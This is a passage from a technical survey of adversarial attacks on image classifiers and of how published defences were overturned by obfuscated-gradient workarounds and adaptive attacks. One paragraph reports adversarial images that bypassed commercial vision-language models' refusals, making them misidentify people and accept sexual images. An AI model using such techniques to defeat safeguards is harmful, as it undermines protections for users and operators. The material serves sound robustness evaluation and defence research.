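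Multi-step training can therefore also reach a degenerate minimum if the attack is poorly suited to the loss. The ℓ∞-trained network scored 78.1% against ℓ2 PGD, more than the 74.7% of the network trained on that attack. Training with ℓ2 PGD had missed a solution that was better by its own objective, and the ℓ2-trained network was actually more robust as a result.

A network trained on several attacks separately may also be vulnerable to mixtures of them. For a linear classifier, a mixture of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise is no worse than the more damaging of the two at full strength, because its effect is a weighted average of theirs. The CIFAR-10 network behaved much like this, with accuracy falling from 61.1% to 58.0% under such mixtures. This averaging argument does not apply to rotations. Tramèr and Boneh combined a partial rotation and shift with ℓ∞ noise from a reduced budget, and tested this on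 networks trained on each kind of change separately. Accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST.

The computation also grows with each attack on the list. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) therefore proposes stochastic training, based on the conjecture that training must cover every kind of change, but not all at once. *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022) treats the difficulty as an optimisation problem, and reports better results from weights that adapt to how smooth the loss is for each kind of change. Both approaches still require developers to know the kinds of change in advance.

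### Attacks that nobody trained for

Kang, Sun and colleagues built a test of robustness to attacks that developers had not anticipated in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019). They trained 48 networks against eight attacks on a 100-class version of ImageNet. Four of the attacks were new and optimised artificial fog, snow, striped noise and changes to an image's JPEG encoding. Random snow or fog barely affected the classifiers, but the optimised versions caused confident errors, even when the snowflakes were fainter.

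Accuracies under different attacks are hard to compare because no common unit relates a snowflake to a pixel change. The researchers therefore scored each network $M$ against each attack $A$ at six strengths:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k, M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)} .$$

Here Acc is the network's accuracy under the attack, and ATA is the best accuracy achieved by adversarial training against that attack. A score of 100 means that the network does as well as networks trained for the attack, though it may still make errors. The last column below averages the scores for the four new attacks together with an ℓ1 attack and an elastic warping of the image. The ℓ∞ budgets are in pixel levels out of 255.

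| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | Mean score on six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, budget 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, budget 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, budget 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, budget 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, budget 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Kang and colleagues conclude that existing defences provide little robustness to unforeseen attacks, but in their own results ℓ∞ training with a budget of four levels tripled the mean score. Beyond eight levels, however, the two scores diverged. The drop in clean accuracy probably explains only part of the decline in the last column, because the ℓ2-trained network also lost ten points of clean accuracy and still had the highest mean score. The mean includes an ℓ1 attack, which may favour ℓ2 training somewhat.

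These results are from 2019, and newer training methods may do better. But deployed systems do not reliably resist even small perturbations, the most studied kind. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) used plain PGD to create adversarial images against publicly available image models, then tested them on six commercial models that answer questions about images, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In hundreds of attempts to make these models misidentify people or accept sexual images they would normally refuse, success rates ranged from 22% to 100%.

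### When the true label changes

All the attacks described so far change the network's answer without changing the correct one. An invariance attack instead alters the image until a person would label it differently, while the network's label stays the same. For example, changing twelve pixels may be enough to close the top of an open 4 and turn it into a 9, in which case a network that still labels the image "4" is wrong.

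Robust accuracy counts that error as a success because it compares the network's answer with the original label. This assumes, as Carlini and colleagues state, that a change that is small in the chosen norm does not alter the true class. The assumption becomes less safe as the budget grows. Sharma and Chen noticed that PGD with a large budget seemed to turn a handwritten 1 into a 3, although the image was so distorted that they were unsure.

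The two-feature task shows that robustness in one norm can require this kind of error. Suppose the strong feature always equals the label instead of matching it 95% of the time. An ℓ1 attacker who reverses that feature has arguably changed the true class. A classifier that relies on the weak features gives the same answer as before and scores well for ℓ1 robustness, even though it ignores the one feature that determines the label.

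Training with a larger perturbation budget can encourage a network to keep its answer when the correct label has changed, because it rewards the network for giving the same answer throughout a region that may contain other classes. A stronger search for perturbations that change the network's answer will not find these errors. Evaluators have to ask people to label the altered images, or choose a budget small enough that the correct labels do not change.

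### Whether an outside attack refutes the claim

Carlini and colleagues argue that an attack breaks a defence only if it stays within the defender's stated threat model. An attack outside that model may be important research, because it can show that the defence has little practical use, but it does not disprove the defender's claim, which did not cover such attacks. They reason that a scientific claim must be falsifiable. If critics could choose a new kind of change after seeing the defence, they could trivially defeat every defence, for example by replacing the whole image, and no experiment could separate good defences from bad ones. Tramèr and Boneh likewise call it somewhat unfair to say that the MNIST network "overfits", since it does what its developers trained it to do and the trade-off between norms may be inevitable.

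Resistance to small perturbations can be useful even if a model still fails on rotated images. In the attacks by Zhang and colleagues, for example, the user must see an ordinary picture while the model responds to something else, so a visible change would reveal the attack.

The opposing argument is that attackers have no reason to stay within a norm bound. Kang and colleagues give the example of online advertisers, who alter their adverts to get past ad blockers trained on earlier ones. On this view, robustness to small ℓ∞ changes is valuable mainly as a step towards general robustness, and an attack outside the training perturbations tests whether a defence has taken that step. The best evidence comes from MNIST. Much of the network's high ℓ∞ score there came from a threshold that developers could have added by hand, although the score had seemed to show that the network had learned what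 digits look like. The network then failed when an attacker changed four pixels.

Schott and colleagues measured 88% for the PGD-trained network at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, close to the original figure of 89%. The results in other norms do count against the broader claim by Mądry and colleagues that their findings suggest "secure neural networks are within reach". The ImageNet scores give some support to the idea that ℓ∞ training is a step towards general robustness, since moderate ℓ∞ training helped against attacks that it had not covered. But the same scores show that raising a network's ℓ∞ robustness can also lower its robustness to other changes, so developers still have to measure those separately.

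## Obfuscated gradients and false readings of robustness

Published robustness figures have often been far too high, even for the perturbations they are supposed to cover. An attack can fail because its gradients are useless, it stops too early, or the computer rounds a small number to zero. An evaluator who doesn't notice will count each failure as an attack that the network withstood.

### True risk and measured risk

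Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, separate the quantity that evaluators want from the one they measure. The true adversarial risk is the quantity that adversarial training tries to minimise, the average worst-case loss over the allowed images $N(x)$. An evaluator can only run an attack $a$ and measure a surrogate:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x' \in N(x)} \ell(\theta, x', y)\Big], \qquad \hat{L}(\theta, a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta, a(x), y)\big].$$

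They call the difference, $L(\theta) - \hat{L}(\theta, a)$, the model's obscurity to the attack. If $\ell$ is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct label, obscurity is how much the evaluation overstates robust accuracy.

The error caused by obfuscated gradients always overstates robustness, however many images the evaluator uses. Sampling error in an ordinary accuracy test, by contrast, can go either way and shrinks as the test set grows. Obfuscated gradients can also mislead research, because developers who keep the designs that score best against a particular attack may be selecting for obfuscation.

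Evaluators can often predict obscurity from a defence's design by asking whether the attack would find adversarial examples if they existed. The winner of the NIPS 2017 competition, for example, used a second network to clean each image before classification. Its designers ran a "white-box" test with examples made on the classifier alone. When Uesato and colleagues repeated that test on ImageNet with a budget of two levels, accuracy was 75%, but it fell to 0% when they ran PGD through both networks.

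An attack can also fail when its gradients are informative. Xia, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that attacks maximise a stand-in for misclassification, such as cross-entropy (the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability), and that the image with the highest loss may still be classified correctly. Suppose an attack on a three-class network can reach two images. On the first, the correct class has probability 0.34 and the others 0.33 each, so the loss is about 1.08 and the label is still right. On the second, the correct class has probability 0.45 and a wrong class 0.55, so the loss is about 0.80 but the label is wrong. An attack that maximises cross-entropy will choose the first image and fail.

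### An attack that does without gradients

To measure obscurity to gradient-based attacks, Uesato and colleagues used SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), which needs only the network's outputs. It tries to lower the margin

$$M(x) = z_y - \max_{j \neq y} z_j ,$$

where the $z$ values are logits, the scores that a network computes before converting them to probabilities. The margin is negative once the network prefers a wrong label. SPSA moves every colour value up or down at random by a small distance $d$, then makes the opposite move, and compares the two margins:

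$$\hat{g} = \frac{M(x + d v) - M(x - d v)}{2d}\, v .$$

Each entry of $v$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. For a linear function with gradient $g$, the fraction equals $\sum_j g_j v_j$. Multiplying it by $v_i$ gives $g_i$ plus terms that average to zero, so the mean of these products over many random directions approaches the gradient. Each direction takes two evaluations of the network, however many pixels the image has. But the estimate is noisy, and the attack needs far more computation than PGD.

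Measuring the slope over a finite distance can be an advantage. The rippled one-dimensional loss described earlier has a misleading slope of +1.7 at zero, but its average slope between −0.3 and +0.3 is about −0.87, which has the right sign.

SPSA reduced the accuracy of an ImageNet classifier protected by JPEG compression from 15% to 0%. It also reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 classifier protected by PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to clean images, from 75% to about 10%.

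### Shattered gradients and a differentiable stand-in

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* identifies three types of gradient masking that designers build into their defences. In one type, shattered gradients, the gradients are missing or incorrect, usually because part of the defence is not differentiable.

Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros that record which thresholds the value exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

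Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked such defences with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass, then replaces the part that has no useful gradient with a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. For thermometer encoding, they replaced each jump with a ramp that starts at the threshold. For JPEG compression, which returns nearly the same image, they used the identity function. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, but over many steps they still lead to adversarial examples. Using the smooth function on the forward pass as well works much worse or not at all, presumably because the attack then targets a different network.

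Thermometer encoding kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under its designers' attack at a budget of 0.031, about eight pixel levels, but BPDA reduced this to 0%. With adversarial training added, accuracy was 80% under the designers' attack and 30% under BPDA, compared with 47% for PGD training without the encoding. The encoding made adversarial training less effective because the network had trained against the designers' weak attack.

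### Random defences and averaged gradients

Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices when they classify an image. One such defence resizes each 299-pixel-wide ImageNet picture to a random width of up to 330 pixels, then places it at a random position within zero padding 331 pixels wide, which gives 12,528 combinations of size and position. A gradient computed for one combination may be a poor guide to the gradient for another.

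The matching technique, Expectation over Transformation, attacks the average output over the random transformations $t$. It relies on the identity

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big],$$

which lets the attacker average gradients from a few random draws at each step. Averaging ten independent draws reduces the noise by a factor of about three.

The designers of the resizing defence optimised their attack against a small fixed set of patterns, measured 32.8% accuracy, and dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible". But an attacker doesn't have to try every pattern at every step, because fresh random draws cover them well enough over the whole attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten.

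Averaging isn't always necessary. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) found that standard PGD worked well against a random choice among ordinarily trained networks of the same design, because the same perturbations fooled all of them. A random choice among more diverse networks could defeat standard PGD, which doesn't use averaging.

### Long computations and a change of variables

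Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a long computation before classifying the image, because backpropagation multiplies the effects of all the steps. Over 100 steps, shrinking the gradient by 10% at each step leaves about 0.003% of it, while enlarging it by 10% at each step makes it almost 14,000 times larger.

Defense-GAN is a defence of this type for handwritten digits. Its generator $G$ turns a list of numbers $z$ into a picture of a digit. Given an input, the defence searches step by step for the $z$ whose picture is closest to the input, then classifies that picture instead.

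The attacker can avoid differentiating through the search by working with $z$ directly. In general, if a defence cleans images with a function $g$ before classifying them with $f$, the attacker looks for a differentiable function $h$ such that

$$g(h(z)) = h(z) \quad \text{for all } z .$$

The cleaning step leaves every image $h(z)$ unchanged, so the attacker needs only the gradient of the classifier's output, $f(h(z))$. For Defense-GAN, $h$ is the generator. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found generated images that were close to the original digits but were mislabelled by the classifier.

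A perfect search would return these pictures unchanged, so the defence would have 0% accuracy. The actual search is imprecise and often alters them. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on only 45% of digits.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined the nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks circumvented six of the seven completely and the other, Defense-GAN, partially.

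| Defence | Dataset | Gradient problem | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations, including JPEG | ImageNet | shattered | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | stochastic | 0% |
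| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| PGD adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | none found | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | none found | 15% |

The rows are not directly comparable because the datasets and budgets differ. Where a defence could be combined with adversarial training, the table shows the defence alone. The attackers did not always use the technique that matches the gradient problem. They broke PixelDefend with BPDA, and their 9% is close to the 10% that Uesato and colleagues reached with SPSA. Local intrinsic dimensionality, which detects adversarial examples by their distance to neighbouring inputs, missed high-confidence examples made without taking the detector into account.

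*Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Carlini, 2020) corrects one of the results. Carlini's re-implementation of that defence, which randomly switches off parts of the network, contained an error, and the original attack fails against the correct version. Adding BPDA reduced accuracy to 0.1%, so the conclusion held, but the error shows that claims to have broken a defence need checking too.

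Athalye, Carlini and Wagner could not invalidate the claims for PGD adversarial training and believe that it does not obfuscate gradients. They also note that its developers had run every test they recommend for obfuscation. Uesato and colleagues used SPSA to check whether a similar network had learned to mask its gradients, as networks do in single-step training. Accuracy was 51% under SPSA and 47% under PGD, and SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. They call this evidence "far from conclusive", but it agrees with the finding by Mądry and colleagues that many random starts led to similar peaks in the loss.

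The robustness claim for the cascade method, which adds examples from an earlier network to single-step training, also held up, but it was modest. The method's developers had tested it with a strong attack and reported about 16% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.015, where PGD training keeps over 70%.

### When ordinary networks defeat an attack

Attacks can fail in similar ways on undefended networks. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained networks to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. For one filled bubble, the two logits were 49.2 and −48.6, so the probability of the wrong class should have been about $3 \times 10^{-43}$. That is too small for 32-bit arithmetic to store at full precision, and the software rounded it to zero.

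The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones. Here both were (1, 0), so the gradient was exactly zero, and after backpropagation it was zero at every pixel too. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD's steps did not change the image. For a similar bubble with logits of 18.5 and −18.1, the wrong class had a probability of about $10^{-16}$, which still gave a usable gradient.

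In one of these networks, an attack using the cross-entropy loss left accuracy at 100% even when it could change every pixel by any amount. When Mahmood and colleagues attacked the margin between the logits instead, accuracy fell to 0% with the same budget. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) had already described gradient masking in undefended networks in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, although Mahmood and colleagues believed that nobody had seen it before.

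Lee and Chandrakasan trace the near-zero losses to large gaps between logits. Multiplying a network's logits by ten changes none of its labels, but it can make the loss on confident predictions too small for the computer to represent. They attacked the surviving images again, using a loss that targets the second most likely class and is large where the original loss is tiny. On one ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 4/255, this reduced accuracy under PGD from 6.3% to 0.1% and accuracy under FGSM from 28.7% to 9.9%.

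An attack with too few steps can also make a training method seem to improve robustness when it doesn't. Lee and Chandrakasan trained a network with unusually strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Its accuracy against five-step PGD was 7.11%, compared with 0.12% for a network trained without the penalty, but fell below 0.1% when the attack ran for 100 steps.

### Adversarial logit pairing

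The number of steps also decided a prominent case on ImageNet. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added a term to adversarial training that penalises differences between the logits for a clean image $x_i$ and its adversarial version $\tilde{x}_i$:

$$J(\theta) + \lambda\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \big\| z(x_i) - z(\tilde{x}_i) \big\|_2^2 .$$

Here $J$ is the usual training loss, $m$ is the number of images in the batch and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They reported 27.9% accuracy under white-box targeted attacks with a budget of 16/255, compared with 3.9% for their version of PGD training and 0.7% for ordinary training.

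Their tests covered eight attacks, including R+Step-LL, the two-step attack aimed at the least likely label. The multi-step attacks took at most ten steps, each changing a colour value by at most two levels. Ten steps can cover 20 levels, so a value that starts at its original setting can reach the 16-level limit only if nearly all the steps go in the same direction. If two of ten full steps go the wrong way, the value ends up 12 levels away.

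Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the released ImageNet model under the same threat model. Raising the number of PGD steps in the released evaluation code from 20 to 100 substantially lowered the model's accuracy. They then wrote a standard PGD attack and ran it until it stopped improving, for at most 1,000 steps. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the model gave the attacker's chosen label on 98.6% of images. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

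Their plots show that the loss is bumpier around some images than in an ordinary network, and the attack needed more steps to succeed. The pairing penalty may encourage this bumpiness, because it is small whenever the training attack finds only harmless images. Kannan and colleagues replied that the figures in their paper came from other models, which they had not released. The re-evaluation therefore shows that the released model is not robust, but it did not test the network that scored 27.9%.

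Adding attack steps did not always expose false robustness. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) examined two methods from the same paper that require less computation. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of random pairs of clean images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 MNIST digits with a budget of 76.5 levels, or 0.3. The attack in the middle PGD column uses more and larger steps.

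| Training | SPSA | PGD, 40 steps of 2.55 levels | PGD, 200 steps of 50 levels | The same, worst of 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 44.8% | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 54.1% | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| PGD adversarial training | 92.9% | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The 40-step settings in the table are the defaults from earlier work on PGD-trained networks. Evaluating with them overstated the robustness of logit squeezing by at least 65 points. On some images, only a few random starts led to a peak high enough to change the label. If one start in a thousand works, an attack that would almost certainly fail with a single start will almost certainly succeed with 10,000.

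Adversarial logit pairing did better in these tests when combined with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 16 levels, adding pairing to training on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 7.3% to 10.5%. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the gain came from real robustness or from a loss surface that was harder for attacks to search.

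### Warning signs of a failed attack

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists results that suggest an attack has failed because of obfuscated gradients rather than because the network is robust. Each result contradicts something that must hold, or nearly always holds, when attacks work properly.

- Single-step attacks do better than multi-step ones. A multi-step attacker could take the same single step and stop, so a worse result means that the longer search got stuck.
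- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones, although a white-box attacker can use every black-box method too. Adversarial examples transferred from another network cut the adversarially trained thermometer network to 67%, while its designers' white-box attack had left it at 80%.
- An attack with an unlimited budget does not reduce accuracy to zero. Such an attacker can replace the picture with one from another class, so any image that survives shows that the search is faulty.
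- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. Random noise mostly cancels out, so even 100,000 random samples should not beat a search that follows useful gradients.
- A larger budget does not cause more errors, although it includes every change that a smaller one allows. One of the ballot networks scored 17% at four levels, 30% at eight and 65% at sixteen under the cross-entropy attack.

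Researchers still miss such signs. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that two existing tests would have given strong evidence of gradient masking in this recent defence. One test, plotting the loss around an image, revealed a spiky surface with many local minima. Much of the spikiness disappeared when the evaluators held the defence's random choices fixed.

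Measured robustness may be false even when none of these signs appears. Most of the tests compare one attack with another, so they cannot detect the problem when all the attacks miss the same adversarial examples. A network's gradients may also be misleading only near the original image. An attack with an unlimited budget can then move past that region and reduce accuracy to 0%, while the attack at the stated budget keeps failing. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* also points out that the usual tests give only a yes-or-no answer.

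Logit squeezing shows how large the remaining error can be. The true robust accuracy was at most 5.0%, but PGD with 200 large steps from one start would have measured 39.0%. SPSA, which does not use gradients, would have measured 54.1%. It would therefore have done worse than PGD, as expected on a network that does not mask its gradients.

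## Adaptive attacks and the defences they overturned

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it targets. An evaluator who checks every warning sign can still be misled if none of the attacks is adaptive.

The case for requiring adaptive attacks comes from cryptography. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows its whole design and lacks only the key. Users can replace a stolen key more quickly than a leaked design. To meet this standard, a classifier must stay accurate against attackers who study the defence before choosing their attack. An evaluator who runs only attacks that predate the defence may measure much higher accuracy.

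In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) propose an informal "no-free-lunch theorem" that for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. For example, rounding a network's logits very finely hardly changes any label, but it makes every gradient zero and stops both FGSM and PGD. An attacker who knows about the rounding can remove it.

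White-box tests are stricter than Kerckhoffs' principle requires, because the attacker knows even the trained parameters, which are the closest thing a network has to a key. Only the new random choices that a defence makes for each input stay hidden.

An adaptive attack uses knowledge of how the defence works to change what the search aims at or how it computes its gradients. A more thorough search can also make an attack stronger without using this knowledge. For example, Tramèr and colleagues studied a defence that trains several networks together and rewards them for disagreeing about the wrong classes. Its designers had measured 48% accuracy against ten-step attacks. Larger steps reduced this to 26%, 250 steps to 10%, and three attempts per image to 7%. Another general-purpose attack, repeated a few times, brought it to 0%.

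Security researchers also call attackers adaptive if they refine their attack by querying the target repeatedly. *PIPETTE* (2026), a study of attacks on language model agents, calls these attackers "iterative-adaptive" and those who know the defence "defense-adaptive". SPSA is adaptive only in the iterative sense, because it adjusts each step to the network's outputs but runs the same way against every defence.

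### Distillation and ten detectors

Sometimes an attacker needs to know very little about a defence. Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation in 2016. It leaves very large gaps between a network's logits, and rounding can then wipe out the gradient, as it did in the ballot networks. Tramèr and colleagues recount that dividing the logits by a large constant is enough to defeat the defence. If the correct class leads by 200, dividing by 100 reduces the lead to 2 and restores the gradient without changing the label.

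Other designers gave up on labelling adversarial examples correctly and tried to detect and reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods from seven papers against three kinds of attacker:

- A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that there is a detector and attacks the classifier alone.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's design and how its developers trained it, but not its parameters or exact training data.
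- A perfect-knowledge attacker has the parameters too.

Six of the ten methods did much worse than their designers believed, even against the zero-knowledge attacker, who used a better general attack than the original tests did. Against attacks tailored to each method, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

The tailored attacks depended on the choice of loss. Carlini and Wagner found that the obvious choice often made a detector look much more robust than it was. Their attack uses a constant to weigh success against the size of the change, and no constant works well if the loss varies by several orders of magnitude. For a detector that is a separate network, they therefore merged the detector and the ten-class classifier into one function with eleven outputs. One function of this kind keeps the classifier's logits $z_1, \dots, z_{10}$ and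 adds

$$z_{11}(x) = \big(1 + d(x)\big) \cdot \max_{j \le 10} z_j(x),$$

where the detector's score $d(x)$ is positive if it judges the image adversarial. If the largest logit is 8 and $d$ is 0.5, the eleventh output is 12, and the system rejects the image. If $d$ is −0.5, the eleventh output is 4, and the classifier's label stands. An ordinary attack that aims for one of the first ten outputs now has to fool both networks. On MNIST it succeeded every time.

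A related method retrains the classifier with an eleventh class for adversarial examples. It detected FGSM examples almost perfectly, but an attack on the retrained network also succeeded every time, with changes only 10% larger on average than before. Hiding the parameters hardly helped, because an attacker could train a substitute that made similar mistakes. Carlini and Wagner gave the attacker one half of the training data and the defender the other half. The attacker trained a substitute for the defended network, and adversarial examples made on the substitute transferred to the real one.

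### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests of their own

The share of new defences that their designers tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to about a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues asked whether these tests were good enough. They chose thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences, with each defence illustrating a different idea. If they expected two to fail in the same way, they took only one. They found better attacks on all thirteen.

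Tramèr and colleagues reported every defence they had selected, so they did not pick the failures afterwards. But the thirteen defences are not a random sample, so the result does not give the failure rate of published defences in general. They also do not claim that the underlying techniques are worthless. They set out to test the original evaluations and did not try to reduce every accuracy to zero. The designers of twelve defences confirmed the new results, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

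One of the defences, *The Odds are Odd*, is a detector that assumes noise disturbs adversarial examples more than ordinary images. Let $y$ be the predicted class, $i$ any other class, and $m_i(x) = z_y(x) - z_i(x)$ the margin between their logits. The detector adds random noise $\delta$ many times and computes

$$m_i(x) - \mathbb{E}_\delta\big[m_i(x+\delta)\big].$$

The detector rejects an image if adding noise reduces the margin by more than a threshold for any class $i$. An ordinary image might have a margin of 6 that falls to 5.5 under noise, a drop of 0.5. PGD makes the network as confident as possible in the wrong class, so the margin might fall from 30 to 12, a drop of 18. An attack that looks for the smallest successful change stops just past the decision boundary, where the margin might fall from 0.1 to −4, a drop of 4.1. The detector catches both attacks. Running PGD for longer can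 make the attack easier to detect, because it raises the network's confidence further.

The designers had tried to adapt PGD by averaging its gradients over the noise. This makes the wrong label more stable, but the attack still aims for abnormal confidence. Tramèr and colleagues changed the aim. They took an ordinary image $x_t$ from another class and searched for an $x'$ within the budget that minimises

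$$\big\| z(x') - z(x_t) \big\|_2^2 .$$

Tramèr and colleagues attacked a noise-based detector with adversarial images whose logits matched those of an ordinary image, which also gave them ordinary confidence. The detector's designers had reported a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The new attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of the adversarial images. A version with ten sources of noise, which needs thousands of noisy copies to classify one image, caught only 10%. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged the attack's objective over the noise, the detection rate fell to 0%, so the detector rejected adversarial images less often than genuine ones.

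The other defence that deserves a close look is one that Tramèr and colleagues initially expected to survive. It trains a separate detector for each class, using adversarial examples. The detector for class $i$ gives the image a score $h_i(x)$, and the system picks the class with the highest score or rejects the image if every score is low. The designers' adaptive attack maximised

$$\max_{i \neq y} h_i(x'),$$

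the highest score of any wrong class. Suppose that one allowed image scores 9 for the correct class and 7 for a wrong one, while another scores 4 and 4.5. The attack prefers the first image because 7 is more than 4.5, although only the second changes the label. Even a perfect search can therefore fail. Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent.

They replaced it with a targeted loss, $h_t(x') - \max_{i \neq t} h_i(x')$, which is positive exactly when the target class $t$ has the highest score. Once the target led by a small margin, the attack raised $h_t$ alone so that the system would not reject the image. They ran 100 PGD steps towards each of the nine wrong classes and kept the best result. With the threshold set to reject 5% of genuine images, robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, which is lower than ordinary PGD training achieves.

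The table gives other CIFAR-10 results from the same study. The budget was about eight levels, except for ensemble diversity, where it was about 2.5.

| Defence | Main fault in the original test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | relied on gradients and transferred examples | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | unstable arithmetic spoiled the gradient | 57% | under 5% |
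| Max-Mahalanobis loss | used cross-entropy on unusual logits | 24% | under 0.5% |
| Ensemble diversity | too few steps | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | averaged finished perturbations instead of gradients | 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | ignored randomness when computing gradients | 50% | 32% |

The accuracy that remained under attack was not always due to the defence. Mixup inference blends each image with others before classification, and the network it protects scored 42.5% without it. Adversarial training alone gives the kind of network used with ME-Net over 40% accuracy. Adding ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, made the network less robust, probably because the attack used in training was too weak.

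The attack on k-winners-take-all builds on the idea behind the two-step attack. This defence keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so the loss jumps between small plateaus as the image changes, and a gradient describes only the plateau where it is computed. The two-step attack moves away from the original image with one random shift, whereas Tramèr and colleagues estimated the slope over a wider region from 20,000 random shifts at each of 100 steps. This took about two million evaluations per image, far more than the designers used in their own attacks of 20 to 40 steps.

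Three of the thirteen defences combined several networks, and all three failed. He, Wei and colleagues had already concluded in 2017 that ensembles of weak defences are not strong. One of the three, EMPIR, takes a majority vote among networks that store numbers at different precisions. Its designers reported 13.5% accuracy at a budget of 0.1. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' probabilities and ran 100 steps of PGD on the average. This cut accuracy to 1.5% at a smaller budget of 0.031. The attack worked even with an inconsistent loss, which pushes all three networks towards an error when two are enough.

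### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence in 2024 that also combines many predictions, but takes them from inside a single network. It has three parts:

- It makes copies of the image at several resolutions, adds noise and other random changes, and gives the whole stack to the network.
- It attaches a simple classifier to each of several layers, so that every layer produces its own logits.
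- It combines these logits with a rule called CrossMax.

CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits, so each layer's top class scores zero. It then subtracts from each class the highest score that any layer gave it, and uses the third-highest remaining score for each class. If the five layers' remaining scores for a class are 0, −1, −2, −3 and −9, the result is −2. Using the third-highest score prevents one overconfident layer from deciding the outcome. But raising the −9 to −4 doesn't change the result, so the gradient doesn't reflect an attacker's progress in that layer.

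Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, measured with AutoAttack and achieved without adversarial training. They also showed that an unlimited attack aimed at "cat" produced cat-like features on a blank image, an effect researchers had previously seen in robust networks.

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* tests networks trained with the released code. Each row of the table adds to the attack in the row above, except that the 500-step PGD attack replaces AutoAttack.

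| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
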